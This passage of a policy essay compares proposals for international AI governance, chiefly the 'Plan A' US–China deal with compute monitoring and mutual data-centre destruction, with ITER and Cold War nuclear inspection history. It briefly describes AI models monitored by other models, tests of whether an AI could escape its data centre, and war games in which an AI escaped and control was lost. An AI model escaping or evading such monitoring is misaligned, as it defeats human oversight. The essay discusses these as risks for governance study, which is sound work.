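Members may also run their own fusion programmes, and China's has been very successful. Its BEST reactor in Hefei is due to produce more energy than it consumes within a few years. In Deccan Herald's *Clean, limitless energy exists*, the ITER physicist Richard Pitts says China learned a great deal from ITER and now uses that knowledge for its own advances. American researchers also supplied many of the physics analysis tools that China is using to design BEST, according to The Wire China's *China and the U.S. Take Split Approach to Fusion*. ITER's members never agreed to stop work elsewhere, so none of this was cheating, but it shows how a national project can build on shared results and get ahead of the joint one. ITER can still be useful if that happens, but OpenSeek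 would lose its main purpose.

ITER has also been very slow. Its planners first expected to finish construction in 2016 and start experiments in 2020, at a cost of $10 billion. In 2016 they put off full operation until 2035, and in 2024 until 2039, adding $5.2 billion each time. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the latest delay to defective components and the decision to replace a beryllium wall with a tungsten one. These are mostly engineering problems, so they are weak evidence that countries can't work together efficiently. The project has been doing better recently, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine reactor sections almost six months early. But OpenSeek could not tolerate even a small part of ITER's delays, because a year lost to arguments over sites and staff would be longer than America's present lead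 over China.

ITER, however, has survived severe political strain. Russia still takes part despite European sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). Cooperation is easier because ITER's type of fusion, which confines hot gas with magnets, is of little use for designing weapons. Laser fusion is much more sensitive because it lets weapons scientists study the conditions of a nuclear explosion without setting off a bomb. China is building a large laser facility near Mianyang so secretly that few people knew about it until researchers spotted it in satellite images. The US and China share magnetic fusion research with each other but pursue laser fusion separately.

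AI research is much harder to divide this way because its civilian and military uses are closely linked. Rockets posed a similar problem. ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race* recounts that Kennedy proposed a joint moon mission, but Khrushchev refused because he feared exposing Soviet defence secrets.

### One laboratory for the world

OpenSeek would have to stay ahead of its competitors, whereas *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning them. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China could lead its founding, and any other country could join. The paper suggests a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both powers.

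MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. They would undergo strict background checks, work in separate groups on computers not connected to the internet, and face limits on where they could work afterwards. Member states would receive MAGIC's medical and scientific discoveries once its staff had checked that they were safe to release. A national laboratory would therefore have much less to build on than under OpenSeek, where both governments would receive the model itself.

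Outside MAGIC, member states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, and cloud companies would enforce the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2023, which now looks very low. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so Huawei's Horinger data centre, with its 81,000 H100-equivalents, could reach the limit in under nine hours. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to watch more and more computers.

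The ban also has to work better than any check on OpenSeek, because a secret laboratory could overtake MAGIC more easily. OpenSeek would move as fast as it could, whereas MAGIC would move slowly and stop whenever it could not prove a model safe. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to such a ban. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project that would be more feasible than one led by the United Nations, but finds that this project would be less likely to include China.

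A monopoly also raises the question of who could stop MAGIC itself. A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence tries to answer this by combining MAGIC with the threat of sabotage. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute at one or a few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres. It would track chips from the factory to those sites and monitor everything passing between the AI systems and the outside world. The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two war industries of recent enemies under a common authority in the 1950s.

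The organisation could punish a state by cutting off its access to the best models and, in the worst cases, to computing power. The member states could also act against the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off the chips remotely. If ITER's seven members had one vote each, any three could do it. As a last resort, a single state could bomb the sites.

China would have good reasons to like this plan. Beijing could help shut down a dangerous American project without Washington's consent, and the plan would eventually allocate computing power partly by population, with China having about four times as many people as the United States. Washington would be much harder to persuade. The proposal therefore calls for France, Britain and other European states to press both powers to join, partly by warning in advance that they might respond to unregulated AI development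 with sabotage and ultimately missiles. The proposal leaves open whether this would do more good than harm.

The shared off-switch could also make cheating more rewarding. A state with a large hidden stock of chips could persuade enough other members to switch off the shared sites, and then carry on alone.

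## Plan A: joint regulation of AI by the United States and China

OpenSeek and MAGIC would each move the most advanced AI work into a single laboratory. Plan A would instead leave it with existing companies, under rules that the United States and China enforce at home and check in each other's data centres. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the plan in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast.

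Plan A's best-known author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who defended it at length in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

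In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, and the next president has several options. The government can let the companies race. It can slow them by only a few months, so that they still beat China, and perhaps sabotage Chinese AI to gain more time. Or it can make a deal with China, either to stop development altogether (Plan S) or to continue it (Plan A). In the group's sketches of the options without a deal, talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Plan A lets each country inspect the other, because China will not accept a promise it can't check.

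### Counting and moving the chips

Plan A starts by controlling the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories, most importantly TSMC's in Taiwan, can make them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and that inspectors from both countries would make sure they did.

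The two countries would then tell each other where all their existing chips are. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. Plan A estimates that all but about 1.5% of the chips could be found this way.

Smuggling makes such a register harder to compile. Kokotajlo points out that Beijing may not know where the smuggled chips in China are, so even if it sincerely wanted a deal, it might be unable to prove that it was hiding nothing. For this purpose, he says, Beijing's ability to find China's chips matters more than Washington's. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

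Next, both countries move their chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo says governments could start without it by switching the chips off and sending people to check by touch that they are cold. This would be hard to fake but very expensive, because the chips would earn nothing while they were off.

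In the scenario, the two countries stop training new models for about six months in 2029 while they set up the monitoring. They fit existing data centres with devices that prevent large training runs but let the centres keep serving customers. Kokotajlo estimates that the first generation of hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

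### A ceiling that rises in both countries

When training resumes, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train their models in the monitored data centres and keep them below a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. There is no international regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, watches what the other permits, and objects if something alarms it.

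*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical forum post, quotes the scenario's example of how joint regulation would work. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to build models that keep learning after their release. The discovery could be very profitable, but tests done before release would no longer show how a model would behave afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping accepts a ban on condition that the United States adopts it too.

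In the scenario, other countries that have large AI programmes or help make chips join a group called the Consortium over the next year or two. Alexander describes them as little more than observers. They follow the rules and in return receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

### Publishing the research

Plan A's most unusual provision is "total research transparency". Companies would publish a running log of what happens in the data centres they use for training, including the design of their models, their training methods and their safety techniques. They would not publish logs from the data centres that serve customers.

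Kokotajlo prefers public logs to inspections by government auditors. If auditors came once a month, a company could do as it liked between visits, and it might persuade them that a dangerous experiment was harmless safety research. Rival companies would also read public logs, and they have the expertise and the motive to expose the company. Publication would also reveal which values a company was training into its models, making it harder for a chief executive or a president to give them a secret political bias. And it would let other companies and countries catch up, which the authors want because they fear a monopoly.

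The companies would not publish the weights of their best models. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes two reasons. Anyone who has the weights can easily remove a model's safeguards, and a hidden programme could use the weights to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly. In the default forecast, only two months separate AI that outperforms the top human experts from superintelligence.

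China would gain America's best algorithms under these rules, and Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession. The deal would guarantee that the United States keeps its lead in computing power. He suspects that Chinese spies are already getting most of the algorithms, in which case the United States would be giving up less than it seems.

Not all of his co-authors thought publication was necessary, and some expected ordinary auditing to be enough. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes outside auditing as a more limited substitute that could still achieve a lot. One advantage is that companies already let in some of METR's auditors. Kokotajlo thinks publication is probably the part of Plan A least likely to happen.

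### Data centres within the rival's reach

Both countries keep building data centres under Plan A, which creates a new danger if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo says that if the leading companies were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, they might have enough compute by 2033 to reach it in a month. Plan A therefore proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's new data centres, so that a collapse would return both to roughly the compute they had before the deal. This is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

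One electronic method is to make new American chips work only as long as they keep receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips only as long as they keep receiving one from the United States. Either country could then shut down the other's new data centres by no longer sending the code.

Politicians might worry that someone could hack such a system, so Plan A also includes a cruder method. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Kokotajlo thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres in Northern Virginia.

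The host countries would receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. They would also gain power over both superpowers, since they could seize the data centres. Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada and Mongolia as the hosts, and he expects hard bargaining over which countries are chosen and who may destroy what.

If the United States still had its large lead in compute when the deal began, destroying the new chips after a collapse would restore roughly the same lead. But nobody could take back the published algorithms, so the United States would have little or no lead in research.

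### From 2029 to 2040

After the pause in 2029, companies could build AI as good as the top human experts in almost every profession within about a year. They take until the mid-2030s instead, and then the two governments stop them from going further.

Life would still feel fast-paced, because companies could make as many copies of these models as they had chips for, and later put them in charge of robots. As a result, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85% in 2032–33. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and selling permits for them. The income pays for a "citizens' dividend", which people need because only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37.

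Plan A sets this level because, it argues, people can control AI that is no cleverer than a top expert, even if its goals are not quite what its makers intended. Human experts can still judge its work. Other models, trained by different companies and countries, monitor everything it does, and security teams keep testing whether it could escape from its data centre.

Researchers use the time to study how training shapes a model's goals, and retrain and redesign the models until the models are honest in ordinary circumstances. Huge numbers of the improved models then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment on their own in ten years, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed plausibly could within a few years.

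Around 2040, once everyone is convinced that the models are safe, governments give the models a veto over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this last step comes quickly only for the sake of the story, and that people should give the models until 2100 if they need that long to be sure.

### Why not go slower

Plan A stops at about ten years mainly because treaties break down, even though thirty years might seem safer still. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years, according to Alexander. If a US–China deal collapsed before anyone had solved alignment, the race would start again, perhaps in the middle of another crisis.

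They also worry that a longer pause would give a hidden programme more time to succeed. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving. Once a university's computers were enough to build a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every place where somebody might do it. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

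*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would stop development for much longer than Plan A, potentially for decades. The United States would lose its technological lead, as the paper acknowledges, and verification might leak sensitive information. Plan A has similar drawbacks, so the choice between them depends mostly on how long a deal can last and whether more capable AI would help with safety research. The Plan A proposal says a full halt would be preferable if the deal were stable and more capable models would add little to safety. The START precedent gives some support to a longer halt, since it lasted thirty years, three times as long as Plan A needs.

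### Why China might agree

Plan A expects China to have two reasons to sign an agreement. China would be losing the race in 2029, with less compute and weaker models, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It would also share the American fear of losing control of AI.

Kokotajlo admits that neither reason is very persuasive in Beijing at present. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. They would have to change their minds on at least one of these points. More accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face might convince them that AI is dangerous, or they might realise that superintelligence was only a few years away and that they could not catch up in time.

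*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will agree to Plan A. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants, drones and industrial robots. It argues that a rising and confident country would need a lot of persuading to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. That is plausible, but the two countries may never be keen at the same time, because a country that is far ahead will want to press on and one that expects to catch up will want to wait.

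### What the plan assumes about American leaders

Alexander says openly that American leaders in the scenario make only good decisions, while everyone else is meant to behave as they would in real life. The scenario therefore leaves out how Washington would be persuaded to agree, although Kokotajlo thinks the United States would probably be harder to persuade than China. Plan A also predicts that the leading AI companies would oppose it, because it would take away power they would otherwise gain.

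A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects and would have no reason to link them unless they already believed in a race to superintelligence. If they did, the reader argues, they would be unlikely to leave such a dangerous technology to private companies, and the simplest popular policy would be for the government to take those companies over. The scenario does not cover this possibility. A takeover need not prevent a deal with China, but it would remove the competing companies that Plan A relies on to expose each other's mistakes.

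Kokotajlo's evidence that governments can change course quickly includes about a hundred war games run by his group. In several, the players representing the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development, usually after an AI had escaped and usually too late. The group also ran about ten games that began with both countries wanting something like Plan A, and these ended much better on average. Because the organisers assumed the agreement in those games, the results are some evidence of how well it might work but not of how likely governments are to reach it.

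In one game that ended in failure, the countries limited compute without looking at how companies used it. They cut compute so far that safety research made little progress, and a new American administration then abandoned the limits and lost control of the resulting AI. In another failed game, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

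Monitoring can reveal that a state has broken the deal, but Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to make states comply. The researcher Tom Davidson thinks this threat is weaker than the nuclear threat it resembles. A country that launches nuclear missiles can be fairly sure that the other side will fire back, but one that breaks an AI deal might go unpunished. The other side could punish it only by risking the destruction of its own data centres, which would be supporting much of its economy by the mid-2030s.

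Kokotajlo answers that destruction is meant to be painful, since otherwise governments would threaten it over every trade dispute. Governments would still go through with it if they thought they were about to lose everything, but would use tariffs and other ordinary pressure in smaller disputes. He concedes that a president could press ahead with a superintelligence that was probably safe, betting that other countries would not carry out their threat. He still thinks this would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several years to study the danger.

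This answer is more convincing for the early years of the deal than for the later ones. As the data centres grow, a state that breaks out could move faster, so the threat to destroy them becomes more necessary. But destroying them would also do more economic damage, which makes the threat less believable.

Davidson would address this by restricting new data centres and letting algorithms improve. If the deal then broke down, the two sides would have to build more compute before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo considers this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version because a government can destroy data centres but can't undo algorithmic progress, and because the safest kinds of AI may need ten times as much compute as the most efficient ones.

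In another comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader argues that China would gain by signing and then cheating, even if its hidden programme failed, because the deal would slow America down. The project gives such a programme less than a 10% chance of success in its scenario and concludes that it would not be worth trying. Slowing America down would be a real benefit to China, but China would get the same benefit by keeping the deal, without the risk of being caught.

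### Who decides what is dangerous

Even complete logs need interpreting, and the people who interpret them have their own interests. A company wants permission to continue, its government wants the income, and its rivals want it stopped. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI, most likely in the first few years. He thinks publication is the best available protection, because regulators would then hear from a company's rivals as well as from the company.

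*Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the broader complaint that Plan A has detailed rules for watching and destroying compute but none for deciding what to prohibit. The outcome of the 2031 dispute depends on which president can apply more pressure. International agreements are normally meant to replace such contests with agreed procedures, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. The post suggests that the gap is probably there because no procedure would be acceptable to both superpowers. A vote between the two can deadlock, and adding other voters may leave one superpower outvoted.

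The same post points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but only experts could judge whether an AI project had become intolerably dangerous, and they would probably disagree. Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose. He would welcome a better procedure, and he thinks that even transparency and mutual vulnerability would be a big improvement on the present. He may be right, but a government asked to make its economy vulnerable to its rival will want to know beforehand how the two would settle a disagreement.

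### Publishing dangerous methods

The more a company reveals about how it trains its models, the more it helps anyone who wants to build a dangerous one. On the forum LessWrong, where the AI Futures Project also announced the plan, one commenter feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, making controls on large data centres useless. The commenter would restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearances, as the United States does with nuclear weapons, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

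The first answer in Plan A is that the plan slows the search for better algorithms, as in the ban of 2031, and gets most of its progress from additional compute. Kokotajlo adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model was safe, but he is open to stricter limits if governments will support them.

Another participant objected that if the secretive version placed officials from both countries in the laboratories, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm as soon as anyone found it, and each could run it in secret. The commenter accepted that this would still be very bad and hoped mainly to gain time. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from terrorists and small companies for a while, but it would do little to stop the two governments, which are best able to hide a large number of chips, from cheating on each other.

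### Surveillance

Plan A's monitoring goes further than a register of chips, which shows only where computers are. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, governments could tap the optical cables in data centres and read what people send to AI models. By the 2030s, people would be using these models to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government with this access could watch nearly everything important.

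The plan allows some private use, in which the company keeps no record of a conversation. According to the post, the plan would limit this to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, slightly more than Huawei has at Horinger. Another 100 million could run with a partial guarantee of privacy, and up to 100 billion with none. If the world used its whole allowance, about one millionth of the computing power would be fully private. People also couldn't get around this limit by running an advanced model on their own machines, because the plan forbids companies to publish the weights.

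Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse in a race, with fewer companies and much less public knowledge of what they were doing. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban on publishing weights, though he expected lifting the ban would eventually lead to terrorists engineering pandemics. Other participants noted that the American government can already obtain many conversations from AI companies. One participant answered that the government usually needs a legal reason to ask for them, and that direct access to the hardware would remove this obstacle.

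The privacy rules are easier to break than the rest of the deal because neither government has much reason to object if the other spies on its own citizens, while both have a strong reason to make sure the other isn't training a forbidden model. If China's government did spy on its citizens, it would also have less to fear from courts and newspapers than the US government would.

### What each side would pay

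Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle which country keeps the lead. The concessions that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China.

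Kokotajlo regards these terms as negotiable. If publication is too generous to China, the United States can ask for something in return, such as a larger guaranteed lead in compute. Friedman objects that there may be no terms that both governments would accept. How serious this problem is depends on what each government expects to happen without a deal, since one that thinks the race will probably end in disaster can accept quite an unequal bargain.

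Mutual destruction of compute adds another risk, because governments might use it for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes scenarios in which China destroys both countries' new compute because its economy depends less on AI, or an unstable American president does so on impulse. Both governments would accept a definite new vulnerability in exchange for protection from a danger that many of their officials still consider speculative.

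Partly in response to such criticism, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because an offer is more believable from a country that has already restricted its own companies. One rule might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training. He guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50%. China would catch up a little, but he expects it to slow down too, because its laboratories copy so much from American ones. This effect would weaken if Chinese laboratories made more discoveries of their own.

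## Nuclear inspection and the Soviet Union, 1946 to 1987

Under Plan A, China would have to let American auditors into its data centres. The Soviet Union, another closed state, faced similar demands over nuclear weapons for four decades. It rejected an international atomic authority in 1946, and in 1963 it haggled over a handful of inspections a year. In 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory for up to thirteen years.

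### Enough access, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) suggests that Moscow could have refused inspection to protect military secrets, even if it did not intend to cheat. On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a state's bases and factories, shows whether the state is keeping an agreement. But inspectors also learn things that would help an enemy, such as where the state keeps its weapons and how well they work. Often the state is hiding weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were.

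A deal therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or out-arming the other than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman express the minimum in a formula. If we ignore the lower value of future gains, a state that could arm in secret will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the deal saves the two sides in total, which is the most one side can offer the other for complying. G is how much better off the cheating side would be if it got the new weapons than if it were punished.

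Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%. Inspectors then need at least a one-in-three chance of catching an attempt. If better technology doubles λ to 20%, the minimum rises to 87.5%. Inspectors who catch half of all attempts would then fall far short, though they were good enough before the improvement.

The most access a state can safely allow depends on what else the inspectors would see. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has already revealed much of what they might learn. A closed state has more secrets to lose, especially if the inspectors have to enter military bases. If the other side needs more access than the state can safely allow, they can't reach a deal, even if neither intends to cheat.

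States can avoid the problem by limiting only what they can observe from outside with satellites, intercepts and other "national technical means". American and Soviet negotiators did this in the SALT I agreement of 1972, which limited missile launchers that satellites could count.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led its wartime research, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted an international agreement to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to do this. The authority would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, including uranium mines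 and the plants that make bomb material, and would develop peaceful uses for everyone.

Inspection would be easier if only the authority could own and run plants, because finding a national plant would then be enough to prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the planners thought it almost impossible to hide the whole process from ore mine to finished weapon. MAGIC, the proposed world monopoly on advanced AI, relies on similar reasoning.

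The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He had added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages, as the controls took effect.

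Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. In 1947 it offered periodic inspections of nuclear plants, but each country would still own its plants.

Each plan would have left the other side exposed. Under the American plan, foreigners would have surveyed Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had atomic bombs it could use against them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Opponents of the American plan complained that it "postponed everything essential", according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. Its supporters replied, in a debate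 recorded by the United Nations, that the Soviet Union was offering a ban with no effective means of enforcement.

The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about losing its veto. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without the veto, Moscow could expect to lose a vote on punishments just as heavily.

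Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the plan. Some blame Baruch's attack on the veto and the American insistence on keeping the bomb until the end. Others think Stalin would have built his own bomb whatever Washington offered. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, gives some support to the second view. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

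Stalin also had little reason to accept a deal that would freeze the Soviet Union's disadvantage when it was only a few years from a bomb. China is only months behind the United States in AI models, so its leaders could reason similarly. But a Chinese leader who came to fear losing control of superintelligence would have a reason to sign that Stalin lacked, because Stalin had no reason to fear losing control of his own bomb.

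### Three inspections or seven

By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958. Countries could detect most explosions in the air or the sea from a distance. A deeply buried explosion was harder to identify because the only distant sign was a tremor, which an earthquake could also have caused.

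*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains how scientists tried to tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. But in a weak tremor, background noise can hide this first movement. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons.

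The experts recommended a system with 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships. They expected it to identify 90% of tremors as strong as those from a 5-kiloton explosion. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new tests in Nevada had raised this threshold to about 20 kilotons. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend time and money working out how to evade it.

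Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor to determine whether it was a nuclear test. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, which offered three. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union withdrew this offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". It later offered two or three visits, while the United States had reduced its request to seven by February 1963.

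The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered, though less than either side's rhetoric suggested. By then American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet tremors a year above their chosen threshold. Suppose there were 15, three of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would have a 52% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have an 88% chance. Even with three inspections a year, a country planning a series of tests would run a considerable risk, but one that needed only a single test would have an 80% chance of escaping detection.

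The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work. American negotiators feared that even after the two sides agreed on the number of inspections, Moscow could block them by other means, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. In 1962 the Soviet Union had already rejected an American offer to concentrate most inspections in a part of Siberia with few earthquakes.

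Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a compromise that fits Coe and Vaynman's theory very well. In his 1963 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the remote Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, where there were few military secrets. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections a year nationwide and add two more for the Kuriles alone. Pooling the visits over five years would allow up to seven in a single year, making cheating even riskier. The compromise would give the Americans more of the access they needed while revealing little more about the Soviet armed forces.

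Wiesner admitted that he did not know whether Moscow wanted a test ban. A complete ban also probably lacked the votes in the US Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority. Opponents such as the physicist Edward Teller argued that the Soviet terms amounted to an unpoliced promise.

The nuclear testing pause of 1958 to 1961 showed how a promise without inspections could go wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing in late 1958. On 31 August 1961 Moscow announced that it was ending the pause, and it immediately began its largest series of tests yet. It had not cheated, because it announced the change, but it had obviously been preparing in secret for some time. The United States, the more open country, was caught unready. Its government had not even let the weapons laboratories buy cable, in case this looked like preparation for a test.

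In July 1963 negotiators gave up on a complete ban and agreed to prohibit tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could monitor these tests from outside the others' borders, so the treaty did not provide for inspectors. Underground testing continued, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 such tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

Fears that scientists could not tell explosions from earthquakes turned out to be greatly exaggerated. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales find that by the end of the 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, without the network the experts had recommended.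 Better seismology would have removed one obstacle to a complete ban in 1963, but not the military demand for new weapons.

### Inspectors at the missile factory

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile in the 1970s. It could strike Western Europe with three nuclear warheads, and its launcher could move at night, when satellites were likely to lose track of it. A ban on such missiles would need inspectors on the ground.

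In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials gradually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might have demanded to see factories working on radar or stealth aircraft. Some officials called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

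Reagan and Gorbachev signed a much narrower agreement on 8 December 1987, the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (State Department, 1987), which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country could visit the other's declared missile bases and support sites, count the missiles there and watch their destruction. It could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. These covered current and former sites on an agreed list, and neither country could search anywhere else.

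Most missile factories stayed closed to inspectors, but each side could monitor the gates of one plant in the other country around the clock for up to 13 years. The plants were at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Neither country had allowed this at an arms factory before, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

Votkinsk needed special treatment because it was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25's first stage looked like the SS-20's, and the factory shipped its missiles in closed canisters. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage, where the two missiles differed in size. Inspectors could confirm that a canister did not contain an SS-20 without learning the SS-25's technical secrets.

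The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990, when a missile left Votkinsk during a dispute over whether CargoScan was ready for use. Lifflander (2015) calls this the "Votkinsk missile crisis". The Soviets had also complained that the machine's images showed several centimetres more of the missile than they had accepted. The two sides agreed on technical changes, and inspectors had CargoScan running by the end of the month, according to the same Federation of American Scientists history.

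By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones, for a total of 2,692.

### What changed in Moscow

Coe and Vaynman argue that the deal became possible because both governments came to see inspection as less dangerous. The Americans had found a way to check one factory without learning too much about its other products. Gorbachev and his colleagues had decided that the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him because they thought such discoveries would embarrass the army but do little to help the Americans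 win a war.

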